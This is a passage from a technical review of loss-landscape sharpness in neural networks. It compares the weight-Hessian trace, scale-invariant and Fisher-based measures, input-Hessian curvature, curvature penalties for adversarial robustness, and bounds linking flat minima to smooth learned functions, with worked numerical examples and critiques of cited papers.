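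The flatter classifier, w = 10, can also have the higher test loss. Suppose that 5 per cent of test examples at x = 1 belong to class 0. Both classifiers are then wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the average test loss is 0.23 at w = 2 and 0.50 at w = 10, because a confident mistake adds far more loss than a less confident one.

The one-weight trace is the simplest case of the last-layer formula that Taleghani and colleagues derived. Granziol argues that the effect extends to all the layers of a deep network. When the loss is small, cross-entropy behaves like an exponential. For a network that multiplies its input by three weights, an input of 1 then gives a loss of about exp(−w₁w₂w₃) and a trace of

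(w₂²w₃² + w₁²w₃² + w₁²w₂²) exp(−w₁w₂w₃)

As the weights grow, the first factor grows polynomially while the second shrinks exponentially, so the trace eventually falls toward zero. The trace is 1.10 when all three weights equal 1. It rises slightly as they increase, then falls to 0.016 when all three equal 2 and to below one billionth when all three equal 3.

A training method that keeps the weights small should therefore leave the network sharper. L2 regularisation (also called weight decay) keeps them small by penalising large weights. In the one-weight classifier, a penalty of 0.03w² holds w near 2, where the trace is about 0.1. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as w grows, so w increases throughout training and the trace falls towards zero. Since L2 regularisation usually improves accuracy on new data, Granziol predicts that regularised networks will be both sharper and more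 accurate.

### Granziol's experiments

Granziol trained several image classifiers with and without L2 regularisation. The simplest is logistic regression, whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Granziol reports the Hessian's average eigenvalue, and multiplying that by the number of weights, 7,850, gives the trace. For the deeper networks, where positive and negative eigenvalues could cancel in the trace, Granziol instead reports the Frobenius norm, which is based on the squared eigenvalues.

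| Network and data | Held-out accuracy, no L2 | Held-out accuracy, L2 | Hessian measure | No L2 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 93.48% | 94.08% | Trace | 104 | 134 |
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 94.4% | 96.7% | Frobenius norm | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 73.12% | 77.36% | Frobenius norm | 0.00005 | 0.003 |

In each row the regularised network is sharper and more accurate. The same was true of a wide residual network with 36.5 million weights on CIFAR-100, where regularisation raised validation accuracy by more than 5 percentage points and the top eigenvalue almost 30-fold. Both versions had almost perfect training accuracy, so their fit to the training labels does not explain the difference.

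Granziol also compared SGD with Gadam, a variant of Adam that averages the weights over the later part of training, on VGG-16, another image classifier. On CIFAR-100, Gadam gave better validation accuracy than SGD, but its top eigenvalue was almost 40 times as large. Training accuracy was 99.81 per cent for Gadam and 99.64 per cent for SGD. Both runs used weight decay, so the difference in sharpness was not simply due to penalising the weights of only one network.

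The experiments are good evidence against the rule that flatter is always better, but they are weaker support for Granziol's conclusion that researchers should abandon the trace and its relatives when studying generalisation. Only the logistic regression yields a trace, which rose by 30 per cent while accuracy rose by 0.6 points, or 30 of the 5,000 validation images. Between medium and strong regularisation, the trace rose from 120 to 134 and the model classified four more images correctly.

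The much larger ratios come from networks with batch normalisation, where confidence is not the only possible cause. Regularisation shrinks the weights before a normalisation layer, and smaller weights there mean higher curvature even if the network computes the same function. The scale problem that Granziol sets aside may therefore account for part of the paper's strongest results. The measured curvature also depends on whether the layer uses the mean and spread of the current batch, as it does during training, or fixed averages, as it does afterwards. Granziol prefers the fixed averages because the network uses them to make its predictions. For the wide residual network, switching to them increased the ratio between the top eigenvalues from almost 30 to nearly 1,000.

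Comparing networks at the same training loss reduces the confidence effect, because their confidence is then roughly similar. Some of the effect remains, since networks with the same average loss can still differ in confidence on individual examples. With squared loss the problem mostly disappears, because each output has to match a given number and so cannot grow without limit.

### Measures that survive rescaling

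Several researchers have tried to repair the trace. The simplest repair multiplies the Hessian by the weight vector on both sides, giving wᵀHw. Rescaling the weights divides the Hessian's entries by the factors that multiply the corresponding weights, so the product stays the same. It also stays the same under every other linear change of coordinates. However, wᵀHw measures curvature only along the direction in which all weights grow in proportion. In a ReLU network with K layers and no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), multiplying all weights by 1 + t multiplies the output by (1 + t)^K. With squared loss, wᵀHw at an interpolating solution is therefore K² times the mean squared target. Every interpolating network of the same depth gets the same value, so the measure cannot rank them.

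The adaptive Hessian, the weight-scaled matrix behind Cheng and colleagues' finite-scale trace, keeps all the directions. Its trace is

Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ

It is invariant to rescaling a whole layer, and also to multiplying a single hidden unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing ones by the same factor. *ASAM* (2021) applies the same idea to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). It looks for the largest loss among weight shifts ε for which the length of ε/|w| is at most ρ, so a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. *SAMSON* (2022) describes this as turning the ball that SAM searches into an ellipsoid.

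Cheng and colleagues warn that a scale-invariant measure can still differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, the single hidden unit of the network with a = w = 1 can be replaced by k identical units, each with incoming and outgoing weights of 1/√k, without changing the output. The ordinary trace stays at 2, but the adaptive trace falls to 2/k. Splitting units can therefore make a network look as flat as one likes when flatness is measured by the adaptive trace.

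Relative flatness, from Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, comes with an argument for why curvature in the weights should matter for new data. Consider one layer, with weight matrix W and incoming features φ, the activations that the earlier layers compute. Shifting the features from φ to φ + Aφ, for any matrix A, has the same effect on the output as shifting the weights from W to W + WA. A network that tolerates weight shifts in proportion to its weights therefore also tolerates shifts of the features, such as those between a training example and a similar new one. Petzka and colleagues define

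κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ tr Hₛₜ

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows s and t of W, ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is the dot product of the two rows, and Hₛₜ holds the second derivatives with respect to the weights in those rows. With a single output, κ is the squared length of the weights times the layer's trace.

In linear regression, the Hessian depends only on the inputs, so the ordinary trace is the same for all linear models on the same data, good or bad. The extra factor makes relative flatness a constant times |w|², the quantity that ridge regression penalises.

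κ does not change under layer rescaling, but rescaling single units of the feature layer can change it. Take two features of 1 each and outgoing weights of 1 each, with squared loss, so that κ = 2 × 2 = 4. Dividing the first feature by 10 and multiplying its weight by 10 makes κ = 1.01 × 101 = 102.01. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence with a preliminary step that divides each feature by its spread over the training sample and multiplies the weight to match.

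Their measure covers only one layer, and its link to test error requires that the right answer stay the same when the features shift a little. This assumption is reasonable for classifying photographs, but not for regression, where the answer usually changes with the input. For this reason, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) note in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that relative flatness does not extend directly to their regression problems.

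### Fisher-based sharpness

The broadest corrections measure a shift of the weights by how much it changes the network's predictions, instead of by its length. The Fisher matrix G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the log-probability of a label drawn from the network's predicted probabilities. For a small shift δ, δᵀGδ measures how much those probabilities change. *Monge SAM* (2025) describes Fisher SAM, a 2022 method that minimises the largest loss among shifts with δᵀGδ ≤ ρ². Fisher SAM works only for networks that output probabilities.

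*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines the corresponding trace as tr(G⁻¹H), where G is the Fisher matrix and H is the Hessian. Under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates with Jacobian matrix J, G becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹. At a minimum, H changes in the same way, so G⁻¹H becomes JG⁻¹HJ⁻¹, which has the same trace. This holds for layer rescaling and for changes such as θ = η³.

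But so much invariance leaves little to measure. Under cross-entropy, the squared-gradient part of the Hessian is equal to the Fisher matrix on the training inputs. Once a network fits its data well enough for the residual part to vanish, H equals G, and tr(G⁻¹H) is just the number of weights. (If G has no inverse, one can invert it only in the directions that affect the predictions, and the trace counts those directions.)

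The numbers that Ahmed and colleagues report do vary between networks, because they are estimates. The estimate uses only the diagonals of the two matrices and adds a damping constant λ to each Fisher entry, giving the sum of Hᵢᵢ/(Gᵢᵢ + λ). They acknowledge that it is not exactly invariant and attribute this to the diagonal Fisher matrix. For layer rescaling, I think the damping is the more likely cause, since Hᵢᵢ and Gᵢᵢ change by the same factor while λ stays fixed.

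On MNIST their estimate is about 500 times the ordinary trace at every batch size and for both SGD and Adam, so it ranks those networks in the same order as the ordinary trace. A damping constant much larger than the Fisher entries would produce such a fixed ratio. Their bound on the generalisation gap has the sharpness in a denominator, so it gets tighter as sharpness grows, which is the opposite of what they conclude from it.

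The table applies each measure to the small examples above. For the two-weight network, the Fisher row is based on treating squared loss as the log-probability of a normal distribution with variance 1. Relative flatness is computed for the last layer.

| Measure | a = w = 1 | w = 10, a = 0.1 | Unit split in two | Classifier, w = 2 | Classifier, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight trace | 2 | 100.01 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.000045 |
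| wᵀHw | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.0045 |
| Adaptive trace | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.0045 |
| Relative flatness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.0045 |
| Fisher-based trace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Layer rescaling does not change the three measures that multiply by the weights, but they still fall about 90-fold when the classifier becomes more confident. Only the Fisher-based trace does not change with confidence, and it has the same value in every column.

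Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether Granziol's pattern still holds after correcting for layer scale, using relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm, which is built on wᵀGw. On CIFAR and a reduced version of ImageNet, networks trained with weight decay, altered images or SAM were often sharper than plain ones by these measures, and often more accurate. Layer rescaling cannot explain this result, but confidence still can, because regularised networks tend to be less confident and neither measure corrects for that.

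Small networks trained to separate two rings of points, one inside the other, had higher values of both measures when the rings were closer together, although every network classified every training and test point correctly. Sharpness values from different datasets are therefore not comparable, even after the correction for scale. The experiment does not show that flatness fails to rank networks on a single task, because moving the rings changes the task.

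## The trace of the input Hessian

Relative flatness, the adaptive trace and the Fisher-based trace are all attempts to make curvature in the weights depend only on the function the network computes. Curvature with respect to the input already has this property, because the weights affect it only through the network's outputs. For that reason, Borovykh and colleagues propose it as an alternative to the weight trace.

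Write ℓ(x) for the loss on one example as a function of its input x, while the weights stay fixed. If x has d entries, the input trace of the example is

∂²ℓ/∂x₁² + … + ∂²ℓ/∂x_d²

and the input trace of the network is the average over the examples. Two other quantities also describe how a network responds to its input, and writers often use them as if they were the same thing. The input gradient ∇ₓf holds the first derivatives of the output. The output Laplacian Δf is the sum of the output's second derivatives. For the function f(x) = x² at x = 2, with a target of 3, the three numbers are all different:

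| Quantity | Function it differentiates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Output, once | 4 |
| Output Laplacian | Output, twice | 2 |
| Input trace | Loss, twice | 18 |

### Slope and bending

With squared loss, the input trace splits in the same way as the weight trace. Each input entry contributes (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + r ∂²f/∂xᵢ², where r = f − y is the residual, and adding up over the entries gives

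input trace = |∇ₓf|² + rΔf

In the example this is 16 + 1 × 2 = 18. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, derive the same split for the full squared error, which doubles both terms. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, include an extra factor of ½ on the second term. This looks like a mistake, but it has no effect at fitted points, where that term is zero.

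At a point that the network fits exactly, the input trace is therefore the squared slope and does not depend on how the function bends. The line f(x) = 3x has an input trace of 9 wherever it fits the data, although it does not bend. The parabola f(x) = x² bends, but its input trace is 0 at x = 0 if the target there is 0. Borovykh and colleagues describe the input Hessian of the loss as also measuring the curvature of the output function, which is misleading for a network that fits its data.

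When the prediction differs from the target, the input trace also depends on the target. At x = 0, the parabola has an input trace of 2 if the target is −1 and −2 if the target is 1. Rifai and colleagues worry about the term that depends on the target because training on noisy copies of the inputs amounts to adding ½σ² times the input trace to the loss, where σ² is the variance of the noise. If the network's predictions are too low, this penalty shrinks as Δf grows, so noise can encourage strong upward bending. The bending raises the average prediction over the noisy copies, which brings it closer to the target.

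A zero input trace at a training point also doesn't rule out sharp changes in the network's output a short distance away. Rifai and colleagues give the example of a spike, whose slope is zero at its tip and steep beside it. For instance, f(x) = exp(−50x²) fits a training point at x = 0 with target 1, but its prediction drops to 0.14 at x = 0.2. Its input trace at the training point is 0, so a network that memorised a point in this way would look perfectly smooth by this measure.

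The opposite error can also occur, because the trace counts every direction in input space equally. Suppose the second input is 0 in all real data and the network computes f = x₁ + 10x₂. Its input trace at a fitted point is 101, but 100 of that comes from a direction in which the data never vary. Jacobsen and colleagues note that images and similar data lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the input space, and that random noise is almost perpendicular to this surface. They project the noise onto the surface's tangent plane, so that it penalises only the slope along the surface, which is 1 in the example. In their tests on surfaces in three dimensions, noise adapted to the surface improved predictions on strongly curved surfaces and did at least as well as no noise on simpler ones.

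### The kinks of a ReLU network

A plain ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input, so its output Laplacian is zero almost everywhere. With squared loss, its input trace therefore equals the squared slope at every example, whether or not the network fits that example. The network can still bend where its linear pieces meet. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is |x|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0, although its second derivative is zero on both sides.

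Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, account for this bending by treating the Laplacian as a set of infinitely narrow spikes along the kinks, each with a size equal to the change in slope. The spike of |x| has size 2. For networks with one hidden layer that fit their data exactly under squared loss, they prove that if SGD with learning rate η can settle at a solution, a weighted total of its spikes is at most 1/η − ½. The limit is 1.5 for η = 0.5 and 0.5 for η = 1. Kinks near the middle of the data typically get the most weight, and kinks beyond the outermost points get none. A larger learning rate therefore allows less bending between the training points, which the input trace at those points does not measure. The bound limits bending but not slope, since a steep straight line has no kinks.

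Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) prove in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* that the input Hessian of a ReLU classifier's loss has no negative eigenvalues almost everywhere. The loss can still be non-convex in the input because of the kinks. For example, with squared loss, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) and a target of 0, the loss is ½ for negative x and ½(1 − x)² for positive x. Its second derivative is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, but its slope drops from 0 to −1 at the kink, and the slope of a convex function never decreases.

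### Cross-entropy and confidence

A classifier computes a score zⱼ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities pⱼ. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the score zⱼ with respect to the input, and ḡ the average of these gradients weighted by the probabilities. Let yⱼ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss is Σ(pⱼ − yⱼ)gⱼ, and since the derivative of pⱼ is pⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ), differentiating again gives

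input trace = Σ pⱼ|gⱼ − ḡ|² + Σ (pⱼ − yⱼ)Δzⱼ

The first sum measures how much the gradients of the class scores differ from one another, and it corresponds to the squared slope. The second is the residual term, which is zero for ReLU networks. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) derive the full Hessian for these networks in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*. With their formula, computing all the eigenvalues takes about 4.2 seconds for an image classifier with 1,000 classes.

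With two classes, the first sum is p(1 − p)|g₁ − g₂|². For the one-weight classifier this is p(1 − p)w², which equals the adaptive trace at x = 1. Its value there is 0.42 for w = 2 and 0.0045 for w = 10. The input trace falls about 90-fold as the classifier grows more confident, even though the score becomes five times steeper and no decision changes. In a regression network, the input trace at a fitted point remains the squared slope, so it cannot fall while the slope there gets steeper.

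Where the classifier is unsure, the trace increases instead. At x = 0 the probability is always ½, so the trace is w²/4, which rises from 1 to 25. Judged by the trace, the same change in the network therefore smooths the function at confident examples and sharpens it at the boundary between the classes.

Real classifiers show both effects. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) tracked input curvature during training on CIFAR-100. At the training images it rose until the network began to overfit and then fell, while at the validation images it kept rising. They attribute the fall to growing confidence, since training keeps pushing the class scores apart after every training image is classified correctly. Yao and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 per cent training accuracy and 77.68 per cent test accuracy.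 The top eigenvalue of its input Hessian was 2.69 on training images and 200.7 on test images.

### Layer scales and input units

Layer rescaling does not change the input trace. In the two-weight network the slope is aw, so the input trace at the training point is 1 for every rescaled copy, even though the weight trace differs between copies. Splitting a hidden unit in two or describing the weights by other parameters also leaves the input trace unchanged.

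The trace of the input Hessian depends on the units of the inputs. If the inputs are lengths, changing from metres to centimetres divides the slope per unit by 100 and the trace by 10,000. Pixel values that run from 0 to 1 give a trace 65,025 times as large as values that run from 0 to 255.

Rescaling the inputs doesn't change how the trace ranks networks if they all change by the same factor, but it can if they change by different factors. Suppose two fitted networks have slopes of (1, 3) and (2, 1) with respect to two inputs. Their input traces are 10 and 5. If the second input is measured in a unit ten times smaller, its slopes fall to a tenth and the traces become 1.09 and 4.01, which reverses the order. Dividing each input by its standard deviation over the training set provides a common convention, but inputs with equal spreads may not be equally important.

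### The squared Hessian

Positive and negative curvatures can cancel within one example, as at a saddle, or across examples. For instance, the parabola's input trace is 2 for a target of −1 and −2 for a target of 1, so the average is zero.

Garg and colleagues use the trace of H², the sum of the squared eigenvalues, because they want to measure the size of the curvature regardless of its sign. It is 4 for both parabola examples. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, define curvature as the trace of H and describe it as the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, which is correct only if no eigenvalue is negative. They then estimate the trace of H² as well. Both papers use the trace of H² to find training examples that a network has memorised.

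The estimate needs no second derivatives:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x.
2. Draw a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, and compute the gradient again at x + hv, where h is a small step.
3. Subtract the first gradient from the second and divide by h, which gives approximately Hv.
4. Take the squared length of the result, and average over several vectors v.

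The squared length of Hv is vᵀH²v, so this is the Hutchinson estimator applied to H². Both papers use a step of 0.001 and 10 vectors, so they compute 11 gradients per example. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this step is about a quarter of one grey level. Ravikumar and colleagues found that their results held for steps from 0.001 to 0.1 and for 5, 10 or 20 vectors.

The step size h does affect the estimate itself, because a finite step can cross a kink. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) treats this as an advantage, since the exact Hessian of a ReLU network's class scores is zero and so gives no information about anything beyond the nearest kink. But squaring makes the estimate very sensitive to h. For example, if f(x) = ReLU(x) and the target is −1, the exact second derivative of the loss at x = −0.0005 is 0, but a step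 of 0.001 to the right crosses the kink and gives a squared estimate of about 1,000,000. A step of 0.01 gives about 10,000. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same step size.

Squaring also gives more weight to the steepest examples. At a fitted point under squared loss, the trace of H² is the fourth power of the slope. If one network has squared slopes of 4 and 4 at two examples and another has 1 and 6, their average traces of H are 4 and 3.5, while their average traces of H² are 16 and 18.5. Averaging the trace of H² instead of the trace of H therefore reverses which network counts as smoother.

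Within a single example, squaring the eigenvalues gives the largest one more weight. Singla and colleagues prove that when a classifier is confident and has many classes, its input Hessian is close, in terms of squared eigenvalues, to a matrix with only one nonzero eigenvalue. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, the predicted one has probability 0.99, the others share the rest equally, and the gradients gⱼ are perpendicular with length 1. The top eigenvalue then makes up 99.9 per cent of the trace of H² but only half of the trace of H, because the other 998 nonzero eigenvalues are each tiny but together about as large as the top one.

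### The curvature rate

Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, goes beyond second derivatives and measures how fast the derivatives with respect to the input grow from one order to the next. The rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the derivatives' sizes against their order, usually for orders one to four. For sin(10x) the sizes are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so the rate is log 10, or about 2.3. For 100 sin(x) every derivative has size 100, so the rate is 0.

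The rate thus measures how fine a function's wiggles are, not how steep they are. At a fitted point, the squared slope can reach 10,000 for 100 sin(x) but only 100 for sin(10x), so the input trace can rank the two functions in the opposite order from the rate. Changing the units of all inputs together shifts every network's rate by the same amount, so the networks' order stays the same.

Poschl's theory wrongly equates the rate with −log R, where R is the distance from zero within which the function's power series converges. For 1/(1 − x), R is 1 and the formula gives 0, but Poschl's own example correctly lists an infinite rate. The derivatives of this function contain factorials, which grow faster than any exponential. In networks, too, the rate depends on how many orders go into the fit. On Two Moons, a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, it was 1.39, 1.63 and 1.82 when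 the fit stopped at orders 3, 4 and 5.

Across 40 networks trained on clean Two Moons data, with an average test error of 3.42 per cent, the rate had no detectable correlation with test error. Across networks trained on handwritten digits with 0, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels scrambled, the correlation was −0.91, so networks with lower rates tended to make more mistakes. Scrambling labels changes both the rate and the error, so this correlation mostly reflects the level of label noise, but it is still evidence against treating a low rate as a sign of a good network.

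### Penalising input curvature

Most work on penalising input curvature aims to make networks robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that further training on such examples greatly reduced a classifier's input curvature. To test whether the lower curvature caused the robustness, they penalised curvature directly, using a finite-step estimate of the squared eigenvalues along directions where curvature tends to be high. The penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 36.3 per cent against an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels, compared with 43.7 per cent for adversarial training.

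Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, penalise the spectral norm of the margin's Hessian (the most it can stretch a unit vector) rather than its trace. The margin is the predicted class's score minus another class's score. If the margin is m, its slope s and its curvature at most K within a distance R, they prove that any shift of the input that changes the decision must have length at least the smaller of R and m/(s + ½RK). For m = 1, s = 2 and K = 4, the best choice of R gives a bound of 0.37, compared with 0.5 if the margin were linear. On two small image datasets, their penalty made networks more robust to large shifts than a penalty on slope alone did. The method needs smooth activation functions because the exact Hessian of a ReLU network's margin is zero almost everywhere.

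Rifai and colleagues aimed to reduce test error on unaltered data by penalising the squared slope at noisy copies of the inputs. By the averaging rule, this also penalises the squared entries of the output's Hessian. The table compares the test error with and without each penalty.

| Penalty | Data | Error without | Error with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at noisy inputs (Rifai and colleagues) | MNIST | 1.82% | 1.19% |
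| Slope at noisy inputs (Rifai and colleagues) | USPS digits | 5.74% | 4.6% |
| Growth of derivatives (Poschl) | Two Moons, 30% of labels wrong | 32.25% | 32.47% |
| Squared curvature, ResNet-18 (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 5.1% | 18.8% |
| Squared curvature, Wide ResNet (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 16.9% |

The curvature penalty that made the CIFAR-10 classifiers robust also more than tripled their ordinary error. Poschl's penalty cut the curvature rate by 41 per cent and left the error almost unchanged. The improvements on digits came mostly from penalising the slope. Doing so at the clean inputs alone brought the MNIST error down to 1.31 per cent, and adding noise, which brings in the output's curvature, reduced the number of misclassified test images by only another 12 out of 10,000.

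## How flatness in the weights limits the slope of the learned function

If training ends at a flat minimum, a network can have a gentle slope with respect to its input even without a penalty on that slope. The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so an output that is insensitive to the weights can be very sensitive to the input only if the first-layer weights are large or the input is small.

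### A change of input as a change of weights

Let W₁ be the weight matrix of the first layer. The rest of the network receives only the product W₁x. Adding ε to the input adds W₁ε to this product, and Borovykh and colleagues point out that a change Δ in the weights can have exactly the same effect:

W₁(x + ε) = (W₁ + Δ)x, with Δ = W₁εxᵀ/|x|²

For the one-weight network f = wx with w = 3 and x = 2, raising the input by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output, and so does raising the weight by 0.15. More generally, shifting a network's input x by ε changes the output by the same amount as shifting the first-layer weights W₁ by some Δ. The length of Δ is at most ‖W₁‖|ε|/|x|, where ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm of W₁. If the loss on an example hardly changes under any weight shift of the size of Δ, it hardly changes under the input shift ε either.

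The weight change Δ depends on x, so no single Δ reproduces the effect of input noise on all examples. The weight trace avoids this difficulty because it is an average of per-example traces.

The argument also works in only one direction. A network can be smooth around every example and still be at a sharp minimum, because a small change in the weights may not correspond to a small change in the input. In the two-weight network at w = 10 and a = 0.1, raising a by 0.1 doubles the output at x = 1, while the input would have to rise by 1 to have the same effect.

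Borovykh and colleagues split the weight change between the first layer and later ones. They suggest that flat later layers can dampen noise that a sharp first layer lets through, which might explain why deep networks are robust. This is doubtful, since an input shift changes the loss by the same amount however one divides the weight change among the layers. A flat later layer can only give a better guarantee that the change in loss is small.

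### From the weight gradient to the slope

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, turn this translation into an inequality between gradients. Let u be the gradient of the output with respect to the product W₁x. By the chain rule,

∇f with respect to W₁ = uxᵀ, and ∇ₓf = W₁ᵀu

The length of the weight gradient is |u||x|, and the length of the input gradient is at most ‖W₁‖|u|. Therefore

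|∇ₓf|² ≤ (‖W₁‖²/|x|²) × (squared length of the first-layer weight gradient)

Now take squared loss and an interpolating solution, and average over the training examples. The left side becomes the input trace. On the right, the squared gradients average to the first layer's share of the weight trace, which is at most the whole trace. With |x|min for the length of the shortest training input, this gives

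input trace ≤ (‖W₁‖²/|x|min²) × weight trace

The two-weight network f(x) = awx, with one training point at x = 1, y = 1, shows how tight the bound is:

| | a = w = 1 | w = 10, a = 0.1 | w = 0.1, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input trace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight trace | 2 | 100.01 | 100.01 |
| Bound from the whole weight trace | 2 | 10,001 | 1.0001 |
| Bound from the first layer's share | 1 | 1 | 1 |

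The bound is within a factor of two when the layers are balanced, but too loose to be useful when the first-layer weight is 10. It is sensitive to rescaling because it replaces the first layer's share of the trace with the whole trace. Rescaling the layers so that the first is multiplied by α divides the first layer's share by α² and multiplies ‖W₁‖² by α², so their product does not change. But the second layer's share grows by α², and the bound also multiplies this share by ‖W₁‖², so their product grows by α⁴.

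A different bound holds for this network at every scale. The weight trace is a² + w², which is at least 2|aw|, so the magnitude of the slope, |aw|, is at most half the weight trace.

Ma and Ying answer the rescaling problem by arguing, as others do, that training keeps the layers balanced. They also measured ‖W₁‖ while training a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. It rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps and was 2.27 after 50,000. The norm levelled off, but its square, which multiplies the weight trace, still grew almost fivefold. Two networks with the same weight trace can therefore have different guarantees on their slope.

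A single short input can also loosen the bound. If one training input has length 0.1 and the rest have length 1, the factor in front of the trace is 100 times larger than it would be without that input. Such cases are rare because most practitioners normalise their inputs.

With cross-entropy, the same steps bound the squared-gradient part of the input trace by the corresponding part of the weight trace, because the predicted probabilities enter both in the same way. But the bound no longer limits the slope of the class scores, because the weight trace can shrink while the score gets steeper, as the one-weight classifier showed.

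An upper bound does not imply that the two quantities rise and fall together, so Ma and Ying tested whether they do in the FashionMNIST network and in VGG-11, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For each solution, they plotted the root mean square length of the weight gradient against that of the input gradient. They varied the learning rate at a batch size of 20 in one set of runs, and the batch size at a learning rate of 0.1 in another. The two lengths were strongly correlated in every plot, and both were smallest for large learning rates and small batches.

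This is better agreement than the inequality guarantees. But each plot covers one architecture and varies one setting, so the factor that links the two gradients probably changed little from run to run. We can't tell from the plots whether the weight gradient would rank networks of different widths or depths by their slope.

### Why SGD cannot settle where the gradients are large

Ma and Ying explain the effect of the learning rate and batch size through linear stability. Near an interpolating solution, they replace each example's loss with its second-order approximation and ask whether weights that start close to the solution stay close on average. If the weights do not stay close, SGD cannot converge to that solution. Borovykh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a rougher argument.

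Gradient descent on the whole training set is stable only if the top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Suppose the weight gradients of 100 training examples are perpendicular to one another and all have squared length G. The weight Hessian then has 100 eigenvalues of G/100, and its trace is G. Stability requires G/100 ≤ 2/η, so a learning rate of 0.1 allows a trace of up to 2,000. The stability condition for SGD is stricter.

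An SGD step on a single example multiplies the displacement along that example's gradient by 1 − ηG. The displacement grows when the trace G exceeds 2/η, which is 20 at a learning rate of η = 0.1. With batches of B examples, the factor is 1 − ηG/B and the limit is 2B/η, or 200 for batches of ten. Halving the batch size therefore lowers the limit as much as doubling the learning rate.

Real gradients are not perpendicular, and Ma and Ying's theorem for the general case is weaker. Call a solution stable to order k if the average of products of k displacements does not grow. For every single weight wⱼ, they prove that

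(1/n) Σ (∂fᵢ/∂wⱼ)²ᵏ ≤ 2ᵏBᵏ⁻¹/ηᵏ

For k = 1, this limits the average squared derivative to 2/η, regardless of batch size. As k grows, the largest derivatives dominate the average, and the limit on their squares approaches 2B/η, as in the example.

These limits apply to each weight separately, so their sum is a very loose limit on the trace. For a network with 1.46 million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, the trace can be as large as 29 million under the k = 1 limit. The corresponding bound on the input gradient depends on the number of weights only through its 1/(2k) power. For a million weights and a batch size of 1, this factor is 1,000 at k = 1 and 2 at k = 10. But the bound at k = 10 assumes stability to tenth order, a much stronger condition, and it uses a gradient norm that mostly reflects the largest entries.

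Stability explains why SGD does not stay at sharp solutions, but not which of the many flat solutions it reaches.

So far the bounds limit the slope only at the training points. Ma and Ying extend them to nearby inputs by again translating changes in the input into changes in the weights. An input within a distance of δ|x|/‖W₁‖ of a training input x corresponds to a weight shift of length at most δ. If the weight gradient at x stays moderate for all such shifts, so does the slope at all such inputs. This assumption fails for the spike exp(−50x²), whose gradients are small at the training point but large nearby. Ma and Ying then use the extended bound to limit test error, which the next section examines.

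### Deeper layers

The same argument applies to every layer, since each one multiplies its weights by an incoming signal. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, combine the resulting bounds. For a network with K layers and one output, they prove that

|∇ₓf|² ≤ |∇f|² / (T₁² + … + T_K²)

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to all the weights and biases. The number for layer l is

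Tₗ² = (1 + |hₗ|²) / (‖Wₗ‖²‖hₗ′‖²)

Here hₗ is the signal that enters the layer, hₗ′ is its derivative with respect to the network's input, and the 1 comes from the layer's biases. For the first layer, hₗ is x, and this gives Ma and Ying's inequality apart from the bias.

In the two-weight network, which has no biases, T₁² is 1/w² and T₂² is 1/a². The bound is (a² + w²)/(1/w² + 1/a²) = a²w², which is exactly the squared slope in every rescaled copy of the network. More generally, the combined bound always lies between the best and the worst of the single-layer bounds, and layer rescaling changes none of those. However, the combined bound depends on the T's as well as on the weight gradient. As Dherin and colleagues state, a fall in the squared weight gradient lowers the bound on the slope only if the sum of the squared T's does not fall as fast.

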